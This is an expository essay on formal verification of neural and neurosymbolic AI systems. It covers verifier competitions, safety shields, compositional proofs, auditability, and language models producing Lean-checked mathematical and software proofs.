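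### What verification programs can do now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It solved all 18 problems about the largest network, which had 138 million weights. But smaller networks can be harder to verify. On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 weights each, it solved only 123 of 200 problems.

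Another program, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200. The organisers accept a claimed proof unless another program finds a counterexample, and the designers of that set had removed most of the properties with counterexamples, so a program that wrongly claimed proofs could also have done well there. Verification programs have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues say that, in the long term, programs should have to supply proofs that others can check.

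Most of the image problems are about robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels cannot change the answer. Correctness is a much stronger requirement, and it can't be proved here because nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a pedestrian. Specifications are easier to write when each input has a meaning of its own. For example, the ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers that describe the situation. Engineers can state what the advice should be for ranges of those numbers, and three programs solved all 186 of the ACAS Xu problems.

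Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy, even when the network doesn't have to be readable. One competition set uses networks trained specifically for robustness on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks score well over 90%. One of these networks classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

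### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

A symbolic layer can check every output against a specification and repair or reject the ones that fail. Marra and colleagues contrast this with rewards and penalties in training, which make violations less likely but don't guarantee compliance on future inputs. With the semantic loss, one such penalty, about three in ten paths on new grids were still invalid. A layer that rejected those paths would ensure that the system output no invalid ones, without requiring any proof about the network.

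*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes layers that give a probability of zero to any output that may break a constraint. Suppose a network gives three paths probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first path is invalid. The layer sets the first to 0 and can rescale the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The system then picks the second path, which is valid but may not be the shortest, because the layer guarantees only that the output meets the constraint.

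Developers also use "verification" for weaker checks. *Forethought* (2026) presents a system in which a symbolic program controls small language models and checks each of their outputs. The paper explicitly defines "verification" as such checks plus ordinary testing, not as a proof that the whole system is correct.

### A shield for a learning agent

Enforcement is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. It can also work during training, when the agent would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

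For example, imagine a robot that drives down a corridor towards a staircase. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves forward by that number of cells. The specification is that it must never reach the stairs. A robot at speed $v$ that brakes as hard as possible still moves

$$(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells, so a situation is safe if at least that many cells remain. At every step, the shield does the following:

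1. It reads the robot's speed and its distance from the stairs.
2. It calculates the speed and distance that would result from the action the agent proposes.
3. If the result is safe, it lets the action through. Otherwise it makes the robot brake.

Suppose the robot is at speed 3 with five cells left before the edge, and the agent proposes to keep that speed. That would leave two cells, but the robot needs three to stop from speed 3, so the shield brakes instead. The proposed move would have kept the robot on the grid for that step but made a later fall unavoidable. The shield's check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the move, so the agent can be an opaque network.

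The guarantee depends on the distance reading. Suppose the robot is at speed 2 and has one cell left, but its camera system reports three. The shield lets it keep its speed, because moving two cells would appear to leave one, which is enough to stop. The robot moves two cells and falls. If the designer knows that readings are never more than two cells too high, the shield can subtract two from each reading. The guarantee then holds again, but the robot drives more slowly. This correction doesn't help if the network fails to recognise the staircase at all.

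The shield also assumes that the robot moves as the model predicts, which it may not do on a wet floor. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty about perception may require probabilistic guarantees instead, and that reasoning further ahead can take much more computation. Even a network that misses only one staircase in 1,000 has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 1,000 encounters, if its errors are independent.

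### Proofs about the network and the rules together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, prove in advance how much a hybrid's final answer can change. Compiled rules like DeepProbLog's consist of additions, subtractions and multiplications. The researchers attach these operations to the end of the network, so an existing verification program can compute bounds from the pixels through to the answer.

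In the earlier driving example, probabilities of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian gave a probability of 0.92 for stopping. Suppose small changes to the image can move the red-light probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and the pedestrian probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability of stopping then lies between 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82 and 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.965. Two calculations are enough here because a higher probability for either concept always makes stopping more likely. With other rules, a higher probability for a concept can make an answer more likely in some cases and less likely in others. A program may then have to try every combination of lowest and highest values, of which there are $2^n$ for $n$ concepts.

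Without compilation, each of those combinations also requires a #P-hard sum. Manginas and colleagues show that this makes finding exact bounds NP^#P-hard, which is roughly as hard as searching through exponentially many candidates when checking even one is a hard counting problem. Compiling the rules once removes the counting but leaves an NP-hard search for every input. In the worst case, adding rules therefore makes exact verification harder than for the network alone.

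The proposed solution is to accept looser bounds. On sums of several handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the method proved that the answer was robust for 90.6% of two-digit cases and 76.7% of five-digit cases. An exact search through the rules raised the five-digit figure only to 78.3%. With changes ten times larger, the exact search did not finish a single five-digit case in 72 hours.

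They also tested real dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels. One six-layer network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and always to do exactly one of the two actions. The table gives the share of test images for which the method proved that small changes could not make the networks break these rules.

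| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each check took less than a tenth of a second, but the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. The bounds are loose, so the zero in the last row does not show that the networks fail. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks for verification would help a lot. The property is also weaker than it sounds, because the rules apply to the networks' own predictions. If one network fails to detect a red light and the other outputs "accelerate", the outputs still satisfy the rules.

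### A car that never leaves the road

A stronger result is possible if the proof is in two parts. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, look for a property $\psi$ of the network $N$ that is enough to make the whole system safe:

$$\psi(N)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{for every } f,\ \ \psi(f)\Rightarrow \text{the system with } f \text{ is safe}$$

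A verification program proves the part about the network. People prove the rest in a theorem prover, which checks every step of their argument.

One of their examples is a car in a crosswind. At each step, its sideways position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed. The network then adjusts the velocity, using the latest sensor reading $s_{\text{new}}$ and the one before it, $s_{\text{old}}$. The verification program only has to prove that, when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output is within 1.25 of $-2s_{\text{new}}+s_{\text{old}}$. If we put this into the equations of motion, the old positions and velocities cancel, and what remains is

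$$\text{next position}=\text{change in wind}-2e_{\text{new}}+e_{\text{old}}+d$$

where $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are the errors in the two readings and $d$ is the network's deviation of less than 1.25. If the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 units from the centre. Its next reading is then also below 3.25, so the argument applies again at the next step, and at every step after that. The car never leaves the road, however long it drives. Automatic methods that follow the network and the car together can rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

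Daggitt and colleagues also proved, in about 1,200 lines, that a network that sets drug doses always keeps the drug's concentration in the blood within a safe limit. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The proof uses a simplified model of the body, and assumes that each dose has reached its peak before the next one and that the patient's temperature is between 36.5 and 40 degrees. It also relies on the verification program's result, which the theorem prover cannot yet check.

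### The evidence on auditability

An auditor needs to inspect a system's decisions, check them and get mistakes corrected. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 150 eligible papers on hybrids for this purpose and rated five families of designs. Concept bottlenecks and similar pipelines rate high for tracing and correcting decisions but low for verification, because nobody can guarantee that the network will recognise a concept in all conditions. DeepProbLog rates medium for verification. The ratings are based on reasoning about how each design works, not on experiments.

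The survey does cite some impressive measurements. In one medical study, GPT-4 alone had an F1 score of 0.63 at deciding from scan reports which cases to include, while GPT-4 combined with a rule-based expert system scored 1.00. Other evidence is weaker. Guo and colleagues write that clinicians' trust rose from about 67% to 94% in multiple studies when explanations were neuro-symbolic, but they cite only one study, and trust is not evidence that a system is right.

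The survey also says that a planner called SELP never generates unsafe plans, but reports that it was safe 95.2% of the time with drones and 93.6% of the time in tabletop tasks. SELP enforces a formal translation of the user's instructions, and the translation was correct 98% of the time, so some of the failures may come from enforcing the wrong rule. The survey acknowledges that formal reasoning traces, which an auditor would most want to see, appear in only a small fraction of the literature.

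### Guarantees with conditions

A reasoning shortcut can make a guarantee about "pedestrian" worthless even though the proof remains valid. Specifications can also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a dosing network that never gave the drug would satisfy the safety specification above. Marra and colleagues accept both points and say a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their intended meaning. One could conclude that a hybrid only moves the part that nobody can verify.

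Moving it can still be very useful, because a proof with clear conditions reduces what people have to test. Testers of the crosswind car would otherwise have to try long sequences of gusts and hope they had included the worst one. With the proof, they need to find out how quickly the wind changes and how accurate the sensor is, and they can measure the sensor's accuracy in a laboratory.

The same reasoning works for concepts. If someone has proved that the rules give the right decision whenever the concepts are right, then

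$$P(\text{wrong decision})\le e_1+e_2+\dots+e_k$$

where $e_j$ is the error rate of concept $j$. This is true even if the errors are not independent. With three concepts that are each wrong 1% of the time, at most 3% of decisions are wrong, and testers can measure each concept separately instead of trying every combination. But with 21 concepts that are each wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 105%, which is useless. The error rates also apply only to images like those in the test.

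A system can check some of the conditions its proof depends on. The dosing system could withhold a dose and call a doctor when a patient's temperature is above 40 degrees, because the proof doesn't cover that case. It can't detect a broken thermometer in the same way. Engineers can allow for inaccurate measurements because they usually know how far off an instrument can be, and a hybrid can then have much firmer guarantees than testing alone could give. Nobody knows such a limit for a network that detects pedestrians in photographs, so that part of a hybrid needs the same testing as any other neural network.

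## Do language models that write code and proofs avoid the trade-off?

The hybrids described so far connect a network to rules through a fixed list of concepts. The most widely used design today has no such list. A language model reads a request in ordinary language and writes a program, a set of logical formulas, a proof or another symbolic object, and a separate tool then runs or checks it. Marra and colleagues consider such tools already central to the leading models, both in everyday use and as a source of feedback during training.

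If this works, nobody has to give up power for readability, because the network can be as large and opaque as the task requires while people only need to inspect the code or proofs it writes.

### Selling all but three cows

Take an invented word problem. Sam has eight cows and sells all but three. Anyone with more than four cows must register the herd. Must Sam register? A language model might translate the problem into four statements:

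$$\begin{aligned}&\text{before}(\text{sam},8)\\&\text{sold}(\text{sam},5)\\&\text{after}(X,B-S)\leftarrow\text{before}(X,B)\wedge\text{sold}(X,S)\\&\text{register}(X)\leftarrow\text{after}(X,N)\wedge N>4\end{aligned}$$

A solver combines the first three statements and derives that Sam has 8 − 5 = 3 cows left. Three is not more than four, so the last rule does not apply and the answer is no. Solvers do this kind of work far better than people, and Marra and colleagues note that some can handle problems with millions of variables.

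Now suppose the model misreads "all but three" and writes $\text{sold}(\text{sam},3)$. The solver derives that Sam has five cows left and must register. Every step is valid, and the trace faithfully explains what the solver did, but the conclusion assumes that Sam sold three cows rather than all but three. The solver cannot detect the mistake because it never receives the original sentence.

A reader can find the mistake by comparing four lines with the original problem, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only "yes". The comparison gets harder as the translation gets longer.

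### What a solver added in 2025

Chen compared two ways of adding logic to a neural network: the network of logic gates, whose 640-gate version is too large for a person to follow, and a language model that calls a solver. Chen never ran them on the same task, because the gate network cannot read text and the language model is a poor fit for tables. The gate network did about as well as an ordinary network, scoring 78.6% against 75.3% on the breast cancer data and 84.8% against 84.9% on a much larger census table. The gap on the breast cancer data would be only nine patients even if the test had included the whole dataset.

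In the language-model system, Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, writes down relevant facts and if-then statements. A second model translates them into code for a solver called Clingo, which derives the answer. Chen tested the system on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock, that require unstated facts. The baseline was chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering.

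| System | Language model | Correct | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Llama2-7B | 60.6% | 0.6% |
| Solver, with a grammar check | Llama2-7B and CodeQwen1.5-7B | 54.5% | 1.5% |
| Solver, without a grammar check | Llama2-7B | 48.5% | 17.8% |
| Faithful-CoT, an earlier system with a solver | GPT-4 | 54.0% | not reported |

The solver lowered accuracy by six points, and none of these systems did much better than the about 50% expected from guessing. Chen blames the translation step, since Clingo itself makes no mistakes and the first step resembles an ordinary chain of thought. In some cases, one statement contained "1519" and another "16th century", so Clingo could not compare the dates. Translation is probably not the whole explanation, because a chain of thought can reach the right answer even when the stated facts don't imply it, and a solver can't.

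The grammar check blocks any symbol that would make the code invalid. With the check, almost every question got an answer, although that version also used a different model for translation. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the system without the check was right on 59% of the questions it answered, and the system with it on 55%. Many programs that previously would not run now ran but gave the wrong answer.

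These were small models, and current ones translate much better. The robot planner SELP already translated correctly 98% of the time. But better translation does not change what the solver can guarantee.

Chen argues that the opacity of the translation step doesn't matter, because we judge a person's argument by whether the conclusion follows from the premises, not by how the brain retrieved them. That is reasonable for judging the argument's logic, but to rely on the answer, someone still has to check the premises, including whether Sam sold three cows or five.

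### What a proof checker establishes

The strongest examples of this design come from mathematics, where the tool is a proof checker such as Lean. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and its small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models. He argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

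Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success. Its network proposes steps in Lean and learns from the proofs Lean accepts. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean by hand. *AI 170 Lack of Executive Order* reports that a later version, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

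When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and the definitions in the file, but it may not mean what its title says. For example, if a file accidentally defines a "special" number as one that is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof that every special number is a perfect square, because there are no special numbers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends some tests to run before relying on Lean code written by an AI. It also mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that could have let a false proof through, though such bugs are a much smaller worry than a wrong statement.

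| What the model writes | What a successful check establishes | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A logic program | The answer follows from the program | Whether the program matches the question |
| A proof of a theorem | The formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the definitions and statement match the theorem |
| A proof about software | The code has the stated property under the stated conditions | Whether users need that property and will meet those conditions |

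### A theorem, 722 manuscripts and 123 libraries

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The theorem concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger tables, both combine very many such products. The determinant has a fast shortcut, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has none.

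Anthropic's proof shows that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an $n\times n$ table needs at least

$$2^{\,c\,(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations for some constant $c>0$, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The Lean versions, according to Aaronson, certify the proofs to a level considerably beyond what mathematicians usually demand of a journal paper.

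An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the proof's length as 70 pages and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. To confirm that the theorem is true, a mathematician only has to check the final inequality and the definitions of a circuit, its size and the permanent, because the kernel checks the rest. The design works so well in mathematics because a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have far less to check.

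Someone still has to check that the Lean code states the theorem the paper claims to prove. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena post, according to which the code for around 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the post suggests that some of the translations were unfinished.

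That is a mismatch rate of about 13%, and it counts only the most obvious mismatches. A file can also state the right theorem but rely on a faulty definition. According to Xena, nobody had yet tested OpenAI's files systematically for such problems. However, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code. A complete Lean proof of the right statement would have exposed the error.

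Software needs more care because a program's specification is less obvious than a theorem's statement. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, though it sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first. Experts had previously needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one operating system, so the saving in labour is large.

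Each proof covers a particular property. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs, when run on a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out a common source of security holes. The proofs do not show that the library computes the right results, or that it is safe with larger inputs or several threads.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a smaller project of this kind. The company's engineers report that Claude never introduced extra axioms or other cheats, and that the work uncovered a real bug. However, a mistake in the trusted base, which the checker takes for granted, had made one theorem weaker than intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The engineers found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the files, which suggests that checking a specification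 takes deliberate effort even when the proof is automatic.

### Correct proofs that nobody has understood

Checking a proof is different from understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture related to prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines, which would take about 600 eight-hour days to read at one line per second. By comparison, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

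Bad writing, as well as length, can make a proof hard to read. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked another AI model to state two central claims, and it had to piece them together from all over the paper.

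The proof that VP ≠ VNP was easier to follow. A day after it appeared, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow outlined the argument on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof splits into two cases, and the second uses diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". An expert who recognises a familiar technique can treat many pages as one step. So a machine-written proof can be understandable, but checking it in Lean does not make it easier to understand.

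*Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns that AI tools make it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. People who write such papers would probably be unable to explain their results or answer basic questions about them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

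A Lean certificate would settle whether such a paper is correct, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a human author to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that gives evidence of understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The committee's worry is a forecast, not a measurement of how many authors fail to understand their papers. Still, the rule would be pointless if a correct proof guaranteed that its author understood it.

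A proof can be worth understanding even when the theorem is already certain. In a dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow says that people read proofs mostly to learn techniques for proving new theorems, but adds that an AI could now apply the old proof to the new problem. If he is right, one practical reason to read proofs is disappearing. Avigad, Buzzard and other Lean experts (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising all of mathematics in a hurry would more likely do lasting damage than create something people can use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future releases.

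### Understanding the author

A reader may understand every line of a proof and still not know how the model found it. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of one of OpenAI's theorems in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the new proof is correct and recognises that it starts from his paper, but expects to need time to digest it. He calls OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

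A model's written reasoning can also mislead even when it is clear. Yang cites evidence that chains of thought do not faithfully reflect the computation inside a language model. An auditor who reads one can reject a bad step but cannot trace it to its cause. Yang therefore wants hybrids with readable checkpoints inside the computation. In Yang's example, a customer-service system shows the size of a refund before paying it, so that a person can stop or change it.

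Kleppmann's answer to this seems right for a proof of a theorem, because the theorem is equally true whether the proof came from a mathematician, an honest model or a model that found it by accident. The author matters more for software, because a specification rarely covers everything. A library without memory errors could still send passwords to a stranger, and a proof about memory would not reveal it. If the author might have written code like that, someone has to read the code or extend the specification.

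Many requests have no formal specification. For example, nobody can formally define what makes a summary fair or medical advice appropriate, so a proof checker can't verify that a model's response meets those standards. For these tasks, users still have only an opaque network and a plausible explanation.

### Scaling or built-in structure

Researchers disagree about what the success of these systems shows. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the view that "scaling is all you need", or that larger networks with more data and computation will be enough. They argue that large models still have problems with reliable symbolic reasoning, and they consider hybrids the most promising path.

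The dispute is old. Gary Marcus made a similar case in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light. Marcus replied that most researchers avoided symbols for sociological reasons rather than out of logical necessity.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first, but that two general methods, search and learning, eventually overtake these systems by using more computation. The history of CLEVRER, the benchmark of questions about colliding objects, fits this pattern, since a transformer without a symbolic program overtook the hybrid within a year.

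Both sides can find support in the results of 2026. Belle and Marcus could point out that Lean let people trust proofs that nobody had read, and that checkers also provide feedback during training. Sutton's defenders could reply that a network found the proofs, sometimes with no formal checker involved. Aaronson describes a paper that solves a long-standing problem about connecting the points of a network at the lowest cost. Its three human authors write that an OpenAI model generated all the main ideas and that they verified the argument themselves. Such results make it hard to claim that large networks cannot carry out long, exact reasoning, which was the main objection to relying on scale.

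Lean is also an unusual example of the built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. Unlike MYCIN's rules or Cyc's assertions, the rules in Lean's kernel determine only whether a step is valid, not which step to try. A supporter of Sutton can accept Lean as a general tool that becomes more useful as the network improves. The disagreement is therefore about whether symbols belong inside the system that does the reasoning, where Yang wants them, or only outside it.

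### Whether tool use makes a hybrid

Some of the dispute depends on what counts as a hybrid. An early survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defines the field broadly as bringing the neural and symbolic traditions together "for added value". In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, the symbolic part can be any computer program that a language model uses as a tool for reasoning. This definition covers DeepMind's Alpha systems and language models with tools, and therefore most current AI assistants.

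Mättas and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires well-defined symbols to take part in learning or inference. The model has to produce something explicit, such as a query, a plan or a proof, that a program then runs or checks. Looking up a document or calling a tool is not enough. Chen's system and AlphaProof meet both definitions, but a chatbot that reads a web page before it answers does not meet the narrower one.

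Under the narrow definition, the model in OpenAI's manuscripts acted as a plain neural network when it wrote a proof in English, but it formed a hybrid with the Lean kernel when it wrote a proof in Lean and the kernel checked it. This is strange because the mathematical idea may be the same in both cases. It is fair to call the checked proof a success for hybrids if the claim is about how certain the result is, but this is much less clear if the claim is about who or what found the proof.

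Researchers could separate these claims by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, giving only one of them feedback from a proof checker, and testing both on new problems without tools. If the copy trained with the checker proved more theorems, that would show that the symbolic checker helps to find proofs as well as to verify them. Finished proofs are not enough to settle this because they do not show what the same model would have proved without the checker.
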